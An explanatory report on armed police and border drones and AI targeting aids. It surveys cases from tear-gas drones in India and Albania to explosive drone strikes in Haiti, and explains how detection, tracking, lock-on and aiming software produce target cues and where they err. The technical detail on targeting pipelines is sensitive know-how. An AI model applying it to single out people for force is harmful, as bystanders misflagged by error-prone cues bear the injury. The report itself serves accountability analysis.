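# Armed Drones and AI Targeting Aids in Border and Crowd Control: Accountability When a Human Operator Is Nominally in Charge

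## Armed drones in border and crowd control today

Police forces and border agencies have flown drones with cameras for more than a decade. A few now also fly armed drones, most often carrying tear gas for use on crowds, and in Haiti a government task force uses drones to kill. Over the same period, software that picks a person out of a video and keeps the camera on them has become ordinary police equipment. Critics ask who decides to use force when weapons and tracking software are combined, and officials and manufacturers usually answer that a human does. How much that answer means depends on what the human can see, know and refuse, and on whether anyone is held accountable for a mistake.

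An armed drone is a remotely flown or partly self-flying aircraft that carries a weapon. The weapon can be lethal, such as an explosive charge, or less-lethal, meaning it is intended to hurt, repel or incapacitate without killing. Less-lethal weapons include tear gas, pepper balls, sponge rounds and electric-shock weapons such as the Taser. They can still kill. *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (Crowley, 2015), a survey of such equipment, warns of serious injury and death where people inhale too much gas or cannot get away from it. A targeting aid is software that finds, follows, ranks or aims at people or objects for a human who uses a weapon. Its output, such as a box drawn around a person on a screen, is called a target cue. The operator is the person who flies the drone, approves the target or releases the weapon. In a larger force, these may be three people in different places.

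An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and engages targets from sensor data without any further human decision. There is no documented case of a police drone of this kind. The harder problem is nominal control, in which a human formally decides but lacks the time, information, understanding or authority to decide otherwise.

Police and soldiers also work under different rules. In *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, Enemark (2021) explains that a soldier in armed conflict may kill an enemy soldier without warning, and may to some extent endanger civilians where military necessity demands it. A police officer has no such licence against a suspect, still less against a bystander. Law-enforcement rules, the human rights standards on police force, require a basis in domestic law, planning that tries to avoid force, strict necessity at the moment of use, harm in proportion to the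 threat, and a proper investigation of any death or serious injury. They also apply to soldiers doing police work. The law of war is stricter on tear gas, however. As Crowley explains, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it in "types and quantities" suited to law enforcement.

### From catalogues to first uses

Interest in arming police drones dates back to at least 2010. According to Enemark, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was reportedly considering equipping its drones that year with weapons to immobilise people "possibly involved in illegal activity", which is a low threshold for using force. CBP's drones seem to have stayed unarmed. On 29 May 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the agency sent a drone with a camera but no weapon to circle over Minneapolis for about three hours. Even so, 35 members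 of Congress objected that such a flight could frighten people away from public life.

Local police also considered arming drones. Crowley describes how the sheriff's office in Montgomery County, Texas, bought a small helicopter drone, the ShadowHawk, in 2011. Its maker advertised options that included a grenade launcher, a shotgun and a Taser projectile. The office planned to use the drone for surveillance at first, but in 2012 its chief deputy said it was considering rubber bullets and tear gas.

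Two years later, the American company Chaotic Moon publicly demonstrated a Taser-armed drone on one of its own interns, who had volunteered. In South Africa, Desert Wolf began selling the Skunk Riot Control Copter and offered it to mining companies as a way to deal with strikes. The Skunk had four paintball barrels, loudspeakers for warnings and room for 4,000 balls. By the company's own figures, it could fire 80 pepper balls a second, enough to use up the full load in 50 seconds. Desert Wolf promised control of "unruly crowds" without danger to protesters' lives, but an operator firing at that rate could not pick out individual stone-throwers. The company also advertised that a single operator could fly several Skunks in formation.

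Crowley's December 2015 survey found many other devices like the Skunk. It covers what he calls "remote control" means of delivering riot control agents, meaning automatic or semi-automatic systems whose operator directs the vehicle or the dispenser at a distance from the target. Some of these devices need a human to authorise the release, while others release the gas when the target sets off a mechanism, with no one in control at that moment. The survey includes fixed indoor dispensers, multiple grenade launchers, ground robots and drones. At a Chinese police exhibition in 2014, one firm showed a video of a hovering drone firing a tear-gas projectile into a building. At a Paris security fair in November 2015, the Israeli company ISPRA showed its Cyclone, a set of twelve small munitions for use from a drone.

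One entry in the survey, the Guardium, is an Israeli unmanned ground vehicle that could run programmed patrols along a border and react to unexpected events according to preset guidelines. Its maker offered it with remotely operated and "non-lethal" weapons, and said the Israeli army had already put it into operation. Crowley could not establish which weapons these were or whether any vehicle in service carried them.

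Most of this evidence shows what firms hoped to sell. The maker of one American robot, the Mega Hurtz, told the researchers that no police force or army had bought it. Crowley warned that distance might make it harder to tell a target from a bystander, that large loads might lead police to gas whole peaceful gatherings, and that research on remote delivery might contribute to fully autonomous weapons. He noted that governments had begun to discuss such weapons for war but had hardly considered their use by police.

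By April 2015, police in Lucknow, in northern India, had bought five drones that could spray pepper. Enemark identifies them as Skunks, but Crowley, writing closer to the event, found no information about the make. The city's police chief called the test flights brilliant and claimed that the drones could "precisely target the mob" in wind and in congested areas. By the end of that year, there were no reports of Lucknow police using them on anyone. Also in 2015, North Dakota became the first US state to legislate in favour of police drones with "nonlethal" weapons. Several other states had by then banned weapons on drones altogether.

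In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. The robot was not a drone, but American police had now killed someone deliberately by remote control. Taser International, which makes the electric-shock weapon, said afterwards that it had received questions about putting one on an autonomous vehicle, and its researchers discussed the idea with potential customers at a police chiefs' conference that year. A 2017 Connecticut bill would have let police put deadly weapons on drones "in limited circumstances", but it failed in committee. The International Association of Chiefs of Police held that police drones should carry no weapons of any kind, because the public would dislike armed drones and might then resist unarmed ones. Enemark points out that this position is weak, since the association's objection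 could fade as opinion shifts.

In spring 2018, Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on crowds during the mass Palestinian demonstrations at the fence between Gaza and Israel, and press photographers recorded it. Enemark wrote in 2021 that there were no reports of police anywhere using armed drones violently, which is true only if one excludes forces on policing duty at a border.

### Tear gas over crowds in India and Albania

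The next well-documented case was in India, where police in the state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers at the Shambhu border in February 2024. Amnesty International immediately objected to the practice. Shambhu lies on the line between two Indian states, Punjab and Haryana, so this was crowd control at an internal boundary. Outlook India traced the drones to DRIISHYA, a company set up in Haryana in 2021. Less than a year before the protest, in April 2023, the state government had described the company's drones as tools for surveying infrastructure, monitoring crops and watching sensitive areas, so a rule covering only aircraft sold as weapons would have missed them.

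Haryana may not have been the first place in India where armed drones were used. Outlook India also relays allegations from the website Counter Currents of four drone bombings in the Bastar region between 2020 and April 2023, during operations against Maoist insurgents. If the allegations are true, those drones dropped explosives in a counter-insurgency, whereas the drones in Haryana dropped gas over a protest.

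Police in Chandigarh, the shared capital of Punjab and Haryana, say they were the second force in India to use tear-gas drones on protesters. According to Hindustan Times, a protest movement called the Qaumi Insaaf Morcha marched on the city on 15 August 2026, Independence Day, and met three layers of barricades. Some protesters tied barricades to tractors and dragged them away. At around two in the afternoon, a few arrived with swords, and the police then sent up the drone. Stones injured at least eight officers that day. Police used 100 tear-gas shells in all and threw most of them by hand, so the drone supplemented their ordinary methods.

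The force's inspector general, Pushpendra Kumar, said that a drone places the shells more accurately, keeps officers out of danger and spares them the gas that blows back when they throw shells by hand. He added that the drone can turn back if civilians might be harmed, and that police would use it only in exceptional cases, where officers risk injury. The senior superintendent, Kanwardeep Kaur, acknowledged that the idea came from Haryana.

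Some of this is plausible. An officer at a safe distance has less cause to act out of fear, which Enemark counts as a benefit for suspects and bystanders as well as for police. But the claim of accuracy comes without any measurement, as it did in Lucknow eleven years earlier. The limit to "exceptional cases" is also weaker than it sounds, because officers risk injury at almost any protest where someone throws stones. The value of being able to turn back depends on how well the operator can see the crowd. In Chandigarh the drone operator stood away from the crowd but had a clear view of the site, which is a fairly strong form of human control, at least on paper. Police also flew a second drone for surveillance and a third with a loudspeaker, through which they tried to negotiate. The account does not mention software that picked out people for any of the three drones.

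A similar case was reported in Europe three months later. On 28 November 2026 thousands of people gathered in Tirana, the Albanian capital, to demand the resignation of Prime Minister Edi Rama. According to ABC News' *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026), the march was peaceful until small masked groups broke away, smashed ministry windows and threw rocks and petrol bombs. Police responded with water cannon and tear gas. TSN's *Протесты переросли в кровавые стычки* reports that the Albanian news outlet Panorama published video of a drone dropping some of the gas on Skanderbeg Square. The health ministry's count of people hurt in the clashes that day reached 47, including protesters, police and journalists. None of the accounts gives a separate figure for injuries caused by the drone-dropped gas.

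UNN's early report, *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026), noted that the drone drops had not been officially confirmed. By 1 December, Sula (2026), in *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation*, was reporting them as fact and as a first for the Albanian police. The country's ombudsman had monitoring teams out on the day of the protest. According to MCN TV's *Plumba gome dhe gaz në protestë, Avokati i Popullit i kërkon policisë* (2026), the ombudsman told the Tirana police to preserve all body-camera, drone and vehicle footage, along with the radio traffic. The office also asked who ordered the force, and requested the time, place, order and warning for each weapon, including drone-dropped gas.

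A bystander's video can show that gas fell from a drone, but it cannot show who chose the spot, what that person saw on the screen or whether anyone warned the crowd first. Koha Jonë's *Komiteti i Helsinkit* (2026) reports that the Albanian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, wants investigators to examine the whole chain of command, including those who authorised or tolerated the use of force, as well as the officers who used it. Prosecutors have opened an investigation, and the ombudsman's report is due before parliament in December 2026.

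### Explosive drones in Haiti

Since March 2025, Haiti's security forces and private contractors have attacked criminal gangs with small quadcopters that carry explosives, often in crowded parts of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counts at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, or nearly nine per operation. The pace was rising, with 57 operations between November and 21 January, compared with 29 in the previous three months. The United Nations office in Haiti attributes the strikes to a special task force set up by the prime minister and supported by the American military company Vectus Global.

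At least 60 of the dead, 17 of them children, were reportedly not members of criminal groups. No court or public inquiry has established who the other 1,183 were. The incident that killed the most children was on 20 September 2025, when a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang was handing out gifts. It killed nine children aged 3 to 12 and one other person who was not in a gang. The campaign was still going on in December 2026, when gang members and relatives of the dead were telling reporters for Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) that it had killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have an obvious interest in a high number, but the relatives' accounts are harder to dismiss because few official accounts exist.

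Human Rights Watch judges the strikes by policing standards, which also cover government contractors, even though governments may want to call this a war, as CBC Barbados' *HRW* (2026) explains. By those standards, a strike on a gathering because gang members are present is very hard to defend. The UN human rights chief called the strikes disproportionate and likely unlawful in October 2025, and four months later the UN office in Haiti saw no sign of any investigation into the deaths and injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians*. The same report describes controllers who track suspects over live video. Children have been among the dead even though humans watch and steer these drones.

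### Unarmed drones that follow people

In the United States, the growth has been in unarmed drones. Under "drone as first responder" programmes, police keep a drone on a launchpad, often on the roof of a public building, and send it to the scene of an emergency call. It often arrives before any officer. Older police drones needed a pilot to fly them by hand, but newer ones largely navigate by themselves while a person at a desk watches the video feed and may supervise several aircraft at once.

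Flights beyond the operator's sight need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sped up the process in April 2025. Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* reports that more than 1,000 agencies had waivers for such programmes by February 2026, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In those ten months or so, the FAA approved more waivers of this type than in the previous seven years. The count includes fire departments, though the great majority are police, and some of the agencies are still deciding whether to use their waivers. Nashville's police dropped their trial in August 2026 after a public outcry.

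Beryl Lipton, an investigator at the foundation, described leaked footage from San Francisco in which police drones steer themselves while locking onto number plates and, particularly, people. Los Angeles uses the same maker, Skydio. The company says its X10 drone can detect a person from more than 8,000 feet and identify one from more than 2,500. Skydio's chief executive has demonstrated two operators running eight drones that automatically pursue people of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* (2026). That is four video feeds per operator, though the demonstration does not show how Los Angeles staffs its flights.

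The city had presented the programme as an emergency service. John Wiseman, a software engineer who analysed the public flight data, counted at least 31 launches over a protest against immigration enforcement on 31 January 2026 and 32 over an anti-Trump rally on 28 March. The flights began hours before any order to disperse. On the evening of 31 January, police fired tear gas at protesters who had refused such an order. The drones, whose cameras can follow one person through a crowd, flew over the same few streets. They carried no tear gas, and there is no evidence that their footage guided the officers who fired it.

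### Whether weapons and targeting aids have come together

On the public record, armed drones and AI targeting aids have mostly gone into service separately. The drones over Shambhu, Chandigarh and Tirana carried tear gas but had no documented targeting aid, while the American first-responder drones have person-following software but no weapon. This is probably because tear gas spreads, so police who want to clear a square need to know where the crowd is and have little use for software that singles out a person. Such software becomes valuable with weapons that hit one person at a time, such as a Taser, a sponge round or a bullet.

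Much of the finding rests on a lack of reports, which is weak evidence because a reporter at a riot can see the gas but not the operator's screen. Many commercial drones also already come with a function that keeps a chosen person in the picture. The lack of reports is weakest as evidence in Haiti, where the drones pursue particular suspects, so software that follows a person would be useful, and where neither the government nor Vectus answered requests for comment. Weapons and targeting aids have also already been combined outside drones, in the remote-controlled gun turrets that Israel has set up in the West Bank, and a start-up has pitched the same combination for the US border as a "Wall of Drones" armed with Tasers.

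The third weakness is the word "separately". Software in an unarmed drone becomes a targeting aid once its output reaches someone who holds a weapon, and police who respond to emergency calls in the United States carry guns. Two aircraft, or an aircraft and an armed officer with a radio, can combine targeting software with a weapon even though no single machine on record does. The table therefore sorts the cases by what is documented about each, and a "no" in the last column means only that no such software is on record.

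| Case | Status | Armed? | Targeting aid documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBP drones, US border, 2010 | Proposed | No; less-lethal weapons under consideration | No |
| Skunk, South Africa, 2014 | Demonstrated at trade fairs and on sale | Yes: pepper balls, solid balls | No |
| Lucknow police, 2015 | Demonstrated in test flights; no use on crowds reported | Yes: pepper | No |
| Dallas police robot, 2016 (ground vehicle) | Deployed | Yes: explosive | No |
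| Gaza fence, 2018 | Deployed | Yes: tear gas | No |
| Haryana police, Shambhu, 2024 | Deployed | Yes: tear gas | No |
| Haiti task force, 2025–26 | Deployed | Yes: explosives | No; controllers track suspects by live video |
| Chandigarh police, August 2026 | Deployed | Yes: tear gas | No; separate surveillance drone |
| Tirana police, November 2026 | Deployed | Yes: tear gas | No |
| US first-responder drones, 2025–26 | Deployed | No | Person-following software, yes; link to a weapon, no |

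## How cameras and software produce a target cue

The operator sees a target cue as a box around a figure, a dot on a map, or a line of text with a time and place. Several programs process the camera images to produce it. One detects people, another tracks them from frame to frame, and others label what they are doing and calculate where on the ground they are. Each program passes on its result but leaves out most of the uncertainty, so the cue looks more certain than the measurements behind it.

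The components of a targeting aid come from ordinary research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, read a sample of 100 computer vision papers and 100 patents that cite such papers. Of these 200 documents, 90% described ways to extract data about people, and 68% dealt specifically with bodies or body parts. An agency that wants a targeting aid can therefore use components that researchers built to count pedestrians or manage traffic.

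The Roborder project put the whole chain together for use at borders. It ran from May 2017 to August 2021 and cost about €8.9 million, 90% of it from the European Union, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ROBORDER*. Research institutes, companies, police forces and the Greek defence ministry set out to build a fleet of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that would patrol largely by themselves and send alerts to a control desk. The system was demonstrated but not deployed. The project planned its trials for border authorities' training grounds, and CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the EU's official summary, describes prototypes and field demonstrations. The robots carried no weapons. Kostas Ioannidis, the technical manager, told The Intercept that they had no authority to act against anyone and were "just monitoring and giving alerts".

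### Cameras, detectors and thresholds

Errors begin at the camera. A daylight camera gives a clear picture in good light. A thermal camera records heat, so it can find people at night or in fog, but it shows a human shape with little detail of the face, the clothing or an object in the hand. Both give worse images from higher up, where a person fills only a few pixels. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research, lists one set of training images of tiny figures and two that include thermal pictures. It also notes that data on altitude, viewing angle and weather can improve detection, which suggests that a detector tuned for one height or season may do worse at a different height or in a different season.

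Roborder's engineers hoped to merge the two kinds of picture so that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. They built a laboratory version but later abandoned it because of limits in the camera set-up (Vrochidis, Kompatsiaris and colleagues, 2021, *Public Final Activity Report*).

The picture then goes to a detector, a program trained on thousands of images in which annotators drew boxes around people. For each image, it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be treated as a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, about 80% of the "person" boxes scored 0.8 contain a person. That check holds only for conditions like those of the test, so a detector that passes it on sunny streets may fail it in tear gas.

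The operator seldom sees the scores. The software compares each one with a threshold, say 0.5, and draws a box only around figures that score above it. A figure that scores 0.51 gets the same box as one that scores 0.99, and a figure that scores 0.49 gets none. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also boxes more statues, lamp-posts and shadows, while raising it removes false boxes but misses some real people. Whoever sets the threshold, who may be an engineer who will never see the crowd, therefore chooses how many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

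In an early test of Roborder's detector, Orfanidis, Apostolidis and colleagues reported in *Autonomous swarm of heterogeneous robots for surveillance operations* an average precision of 0.82 for people, 0.76 for cars and 0.53 for trucks. To calculate average precision for people, the tester moves the detector's confidence threshold from strict to lenient, records at each point what share of the boxes are correct and what share of the real people they cover, and averages the result. An operator works at only one threshold, and the error rate there cannot be worked out from the average, so 0.82 does not mean that 82% of the boxes were right. The figure also combines all heights and light conditions.

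The project set a loose standard for success in identifying illegal activity. The consortium's "highest expectation" was a detection probability of at least 80%, and its "lowest expectation" was a probability below 80%, so any possible result would have fallen within its expectations.

### Following one person through a crowd

A detector processes each frame separately. A second program, the tracker, follows a person across frames. It predicts where each box should be in the next frame, compares the prediction with the new boxes by position, movement and appearance, and gives the best match the same identity number. In Roborder, adding a tracker almost doubled the number of frames the system could process per second and removed some false boxes that appeared only briefly.

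Tracking can fail when people pass behind one another. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes how a target that disappears for several frames may come back with a new number. In that case the system loses the person's history. A worse error occurs when two people cross and the tracker swaps their numbers. If the first person had thrown a stone, the mark for stone-throwing now follows the second. The operator sees an unbroken box on the screen, with no sign that it now follows a different person.

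The method in that paper produced 58.7% fewer identity switches than DeepSORT, an older and widely used tracker. The test used vehicles, which bridges and trees sometimes hide. In a protest, people are hidden mostly by other people, and they look much alike from above.

Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones*, measured how much harder this is. They collected publicly available videos of shopping streets, commercial districts and tourist attractions, filmed by moving drones at various heights and in varying light. Annotators marked 638,718 heads and the paths of 27,866 people. The IDF1 score measures how consistently a tracker keeps the right number on the right person, and 100 is perfect. Five existing trackers scored between 7.3 and 14.2. The researchers' new method scored 41.3, a large improvement, but it is still far from reliable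 for establishing who did what a minute earlier.

A second measure adds up all the mistakes. *A Multi-Drone Multi-View Dataset and Deep Learning Framework for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) gives the formula:

MOTA = 1 − (FP + FN + IDSW) / GT

Here FP is the number of false boxes, FN the number of missed people, IDSW the number of identity switches and GT the number of real people, each summed over all frames. Fan and colleagues' method scored 12.8 out of 100. One of the older trackers scored −7.7 because it made more mistakes than there were people to find.

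Dense crowds are difficult to track partly because one mistake can cause others. Most trackers match each person in one frame with exactly one person in the next, so a wrong match takes the correct one away from somebody else, who must then be matched wrongly too. Fan and colleagues reduced these errors by comparing many points on each head before matching anyone. Nearly all of their gain came from better matching between frames, while head detection improved only slightly, from 28.2 to 29.4 on a scale of 100.

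The counting results support the same conclusion. A tracker can count a crowd by counting the paths it has drawn, but this works only if each person keeps one ID number. In clips with 600 people or more, the best of the older trackers was off by an average of 653 people. The new method, which counts without building a path for each person, was off by an average of 114.

These conditions were favourable for a drone, since the researchers chose videos in which heads were distinguishable, and nobody was running from tear gas. Good scores on other tests may also be poor evidence of how well software works at protests, because VisDrone, a standard collection of drone footage, marks dense crowds as regions to ignore. Vrochidis and colleagues report that, in a limited set of trial scenarios, Roborder followed all objects with more than 90% accuracy across the frames in which they appeared. The software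 slowed down when it handled many objects in several video streams.

### Labelling identity and behaviour

A box with a number shows only that a person is there. A human or software must identify the person or what they are doing before the box can become a reason to use force.

To identify a person, the software usually compares their face with stored photographs and returns the closest matches, each with a similarity score. As with detection, a threshold determines whether the score counts as a match. An operator who then sees a name on the screen cannot tell how close the match was or whether the right person was in the collection.

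Ioannidis said that Roborder's cameras would not recognise faces or estimate age, skin colour or gender, and would register only that an object was human, "nothing more", although he conceded that adding face recognition later was technically possible. According to Vrochidis and colleagues, however, the system's alerts could also include an object's speed, time and place, a prediction of risk and a computed level of severity. One of the events they covered was the presence of objects or vehicles at unusual hours inside an area considered high-risk. A smuggler, a shepherd and a family seeking asylum could all fit that description, so the system could mark any of them as suspect from place and time alone, without face recognition.

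Recognising violence takes a different kind of software, which classifies short video clips. *Vi-SAFE* (2025), from researchers including a team at a Chinese police university, first isolates the people in the picture and then classifies the footage as violent or not violent. It was right for 88% of the clips in RWF-2000, a collection of surveillance footage, compared with 77% for the same classifier without the first step. *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) lists nine detectors from 2021 to 2025 with accuracies from 87% to 95%. Most of the test material in this field is short clips from fixed surveillance cameras.

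None of these figures can be assumed to hold for a drone above a protest. Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, note that models trained on video from fixed cameras perform poorly on shaky video from moving ones. A change of place can also matter, so *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) tests its detectors across three video collections as well as within each. Using a detector on a police drone is always like the harder, cross-collection test, because the crowd below was never in the training data.

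Short clips also leave out what led up to an act. *Short-Window Sliding Learning* cuts long videos into clips of one or two seconds and works from 12 to 15 frames at a time. A man throwing a gas canister away from his children can look the same in such a short clip as a man attacking the police. A label for a whole clip may also be correct but useless for choosing a target, because it indicates that there is a fight but not who is attacking and who is defending.

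In 2018 Singh, Patil and Omkar presented *Eye in the Sky*, a drone system for finding "violent individuals" by their poses. They tested it on volunteers who acted out attacks a few metres below the camera, and about half the people in the images were playing attackers. At a real protest the proportion of attackers is usually tiny, so accuracy in this test doesn't show how often the people flagged at a protest would actually be violent.

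### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 10 people in a crowd of 5,000 are throwing objects, and that a detector flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else (these figures are invented). On average, it will flag 9.5 throwers and about 100 people who threw nothing. An operator who uses force against a flagged person picked at random will therefore hit someone who threw nothing about ten times out of eleven.

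The detector in this example is better than most of those above, but it still produces an overwhelming number of false alarms because there are 499 harmless people for every thrower. The table shows how the result changes with the two error rates.

| Throwers caught | Others wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
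| 95% | 0.2% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| 95% | 0.02% | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |

For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 5,000. A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more throwers, as in the third row. Repeated checks increase the number of people wrongly flagged. If the software examined everyone ten times during an afternoon, with an independent 2% risk each time, it would wrongly flag about 900 people at least once. In practice the risks are not independent, because someone who waves a flag or lifts a child onto their shoulders may set off the software repeatedly while their neighbours never do.

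Such flags can still help an operator decide where to point a camera for a closer look. Checking the 109 flags has a success rate of nine in a hundred, far better than the one in 500 from searching the 5,000 people at random. The harm comes when someone treats a flag as if it were the result of that closer look.

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the same detector wrongly flags 6% of one group of 1,000 people and 1% of the other 4,000 people in the crowd, perhaps because of how the group dresses or because few people like them appeared in the training images. The overall rate is still 2%, but the group receives 60 of the 100 false flags despite being only a fifth of the crowd.

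Large differences of this kind exist in face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Those tests used visa pictures, mugshots and similar photographs, which are clearer than a face filmed from the air. Such differences are harder to measure for drones because the test data often lack the necessary information. Fan and colleagues' annotators recorded where each head was and which person it belonged to. Their results show how errors grow with crowd density, but nobody can use those labels to check whether errors are more common for people with dark skin, headscarves or wheelchairs.

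### Placing the person on a map

An operator watching the drone's video can see the person inside the box, but an officer or a second drone elsewhere needs the person's position on the ground. The software must calculate that position from the drone's height, the camera's direction and where the box is in the picture.

On flat ground, if the drone flies at height h and the camera points at an angle θ from straight down, the centre of the picture is h × tan θ from the point directly below the drone. For example, for a drone at 60 metres with its camera at 45 degrees, that distance is 60 metres. If the true angle is 46 degrees, the distance is 62.1 metres, so the one-degree error moves the calculated position by about 2.1 metres. An error of one degree in the compass direction moves it about 1 metre sideways. In a crowd with two people per square metre, an ellipse extending those distances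 from its centre holds about 14 people.

The error grows as the camera's view gets flatter. If the camera points at 70 degrees, far ahead of the drone, the same one-degree mistake moves the position by more than 9 metres. Uneven ground adds to the error: at 45 degrees, someone on a platform 3 metres high appears 3 metres too far away. Processing delay also adds to it. Roborder's monitoring tool was set to raise a warning only when the processing of a frame lagged by more than two seconds, and the trials stayed under that limit. In two seconds, a person walking briskly at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres, which is more than the pointing error in the earlier example.

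The usual map shows the person as a dot, which doesn't indicate how uncertain their position is. A more accurate symbol would be a patch that grows with the person's distance from the camera and the age of the image.

Roborder's engineers knew that positioning was a weak point. After giving up on merging thermal and daylight images, they combined satellite positioning with motion-sensor data to better estimate the drone's own position. They judged the result by plotting the planned, actual and predicted flight paths and comparing them by eye, which gives no error in metres. They also had to work with flight data that was not synchronised. In the trials, the alerts pointed to what Vrochidis and colleagues call the "approximate area" of an activity, which is precise enough to send a patrol to investigate but not to single out one member of a group.

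### When the cue comes from another device

A shared situational-awareness network merges feeds from drones, towers and officers into one map or screen and passes cues between them. In Roborder, the camera software, radar and other components sent their results to a common message system. Another program combined the results, applied rules and produced alerts for the operator's screen. One component tracked detected objects, looked for signs of an activity and sent an alert once the result reached a threshold. The project did not test the upper and lower limits of that threshold because it had too few scenarios. Vrochidis and colleagues give only a rough estimate that results of "75% plus" led to some level of activity detection.

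An alert of this sort is several steps removed from the image. The operator sees that the severity is high, but not the confidence score of the original box or whether the tracker lost the person behind a tree. Someone watching the video can notice that the "stone" is a telephone, but someone who receives only a position and a label cannot. Their task has changed from judging whether this person is a stone-thrower to finding the stone-thrower at this spot. When the cue travels by police radio, as it may between a drone pilot and an officer on the street, the position may be replaced by a rough description such as "man in a grey hoodie, by the fountain".

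Errors from earlier steps also compound. If 9% of flags correctly identify a thrower, and the tracker then switches to a neighbour in a third of cases, only about 6% of cues still point to a thrower when they arrive. The receiver then has to pick that person out of the 14 or 28 people standing close enough to the dot to be the one it marks.

A second camera at a different angle may see what the first could not, but the operator needs to know whether the two cues are independent. Orfanidis and colleagues describe a system that automatically adjusts patrol routes and the aim of its radar in response to incidents it has identified. If one drone wrongly flags a hiker as a smuggler and the network sends a second drone to the place, the second drone will also find a person there. The map will then show two detections, and an operator may take them for two pieces of evidence, although the second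 confirms only that somebody is present. The same problem arises when two drones run the same software and misidentify a walking stick in the same way.

Recent tools try to give the person receiving an alert more information. Zhou and colleagues worked with six American police agencies on a program that gathers video from several ground robots and uses a language model to describe what is happening. They tested it on 20 patrol videos, half of them filmed at night, in which 22 actors played out incidents such as fights and thefts. Its combined score for finding the incidents and avoiding false alarms was 15% better than that of Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, and the gain was greatest at night. Nine police professionals who tried the program said that it saved them work and that the written explanations gave them more confidence, but they worried about false alarms. A sentence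 such as "a man is forcing open a car door" can help an officer know what to look for in the video. An officer who reads it without watching the video gets no additional evidence, because the model wrote it from the same images that produced the alert, but people tend to follow such advice anyway because of automation bias.

Access to the video can conflict with privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* proposes encrypting footage as soon as a detector reports violence and unlocking it only after several authorised people agree. This would protect bystanders' privacy and preserve the evidence for an investigator. But an officer who received the alert could not check it against that copy before acting.

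### Locking on

An aim or lock function keeps a camera, an aircraft or a weapon pointed at one box. San Francisco's police drones use such a lock, and Israel's turrets in the West Bank connect one to a gun.

A lock shows only that the software keeps finding something in the box that resembles what was there a moment earlier. It doesn't show whether the original flag was right, but it looks like certainty to the operator because the tracked person stays in the middle of the screen while everything else moves. If the tracker confuses two people who brush past each other, the lock moves smoothly to the wrong one. A lock also narrows the view, so the operator may no longer see a child about to walk into the line of fire, or the event that would explain why the tracked person is running.

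To suggest an aim point, the software must also predict where a moving person will be when the projectile arrives, so it has to assume that the person will continue at the same speed in the same direction. People in a panicking crowd stop, turn and duck. A sponge round that the operator aimed at someone's legs may hit that person in the face if they bend down at the wrong moment.

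## When a human operator is really in charge

Once software has found a person, tracked them through a crowd and calculated where to aim, the operator may only have to press a trigger. Officials and manufacturers can still truthfully say that a human is "in the loop", the phrase engineers and diplomats use for a weapon that cannot fire until someone approves. If the weapon fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it, the human is "on the loop". If nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, the human is "out of the loop".

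These terms describe the human's place in the sequence but not what the human knows. An operator who has two seconds to decide, a blurred picture and an order to keep up the pace is in the loop but has only nominal control. Someone on the loop who has a clear view and supervises one slow machine may well stop more mistakes than someone in the loop who has to approve forty cues an hour.

The standard of meaningful human control is meant to capture this difference. It requires that a human actually determine when, where and against whom force is used. Article 36, a British campaign group that helped popularize the phrase in UN talks, also includes how a weapon is used and its effects, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

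Heyns (2017), a South African legal scholar and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that armed drones let humans be physically absent from the place where force is released, and that autonomous weapons systems let them be "psychologically" absent as well, because nobody decides on the spot to open fire. Nominal control produces much the same psychological absence without an autonomous weapon, since an operator can press the button without having decided anything.

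### Five steps from noticing to release

Using force against one person in a crowd takes at least five steps: detecting the person, selecting them from the crowd, judging whether their conduct justifies force, approving the force and using the weapon. An officer with a baton does all five in a few seconds and hardly separates them. A targeting aid separates them, so software may detect and select the person, an operator may judge their conduct, a commander may approve the force and an aircraft may release the weapon.

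Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, similarly separate a weapon's mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger, and point out that each can have a different degree of autonomy. Two weapons can therefore both have a human in the loop but leave different decisions to that human. With a precision-guided munition, a human chooses the target and the munition steers itself towards it. The South Korean Samsung sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets by itself, while a human controls the trigger.

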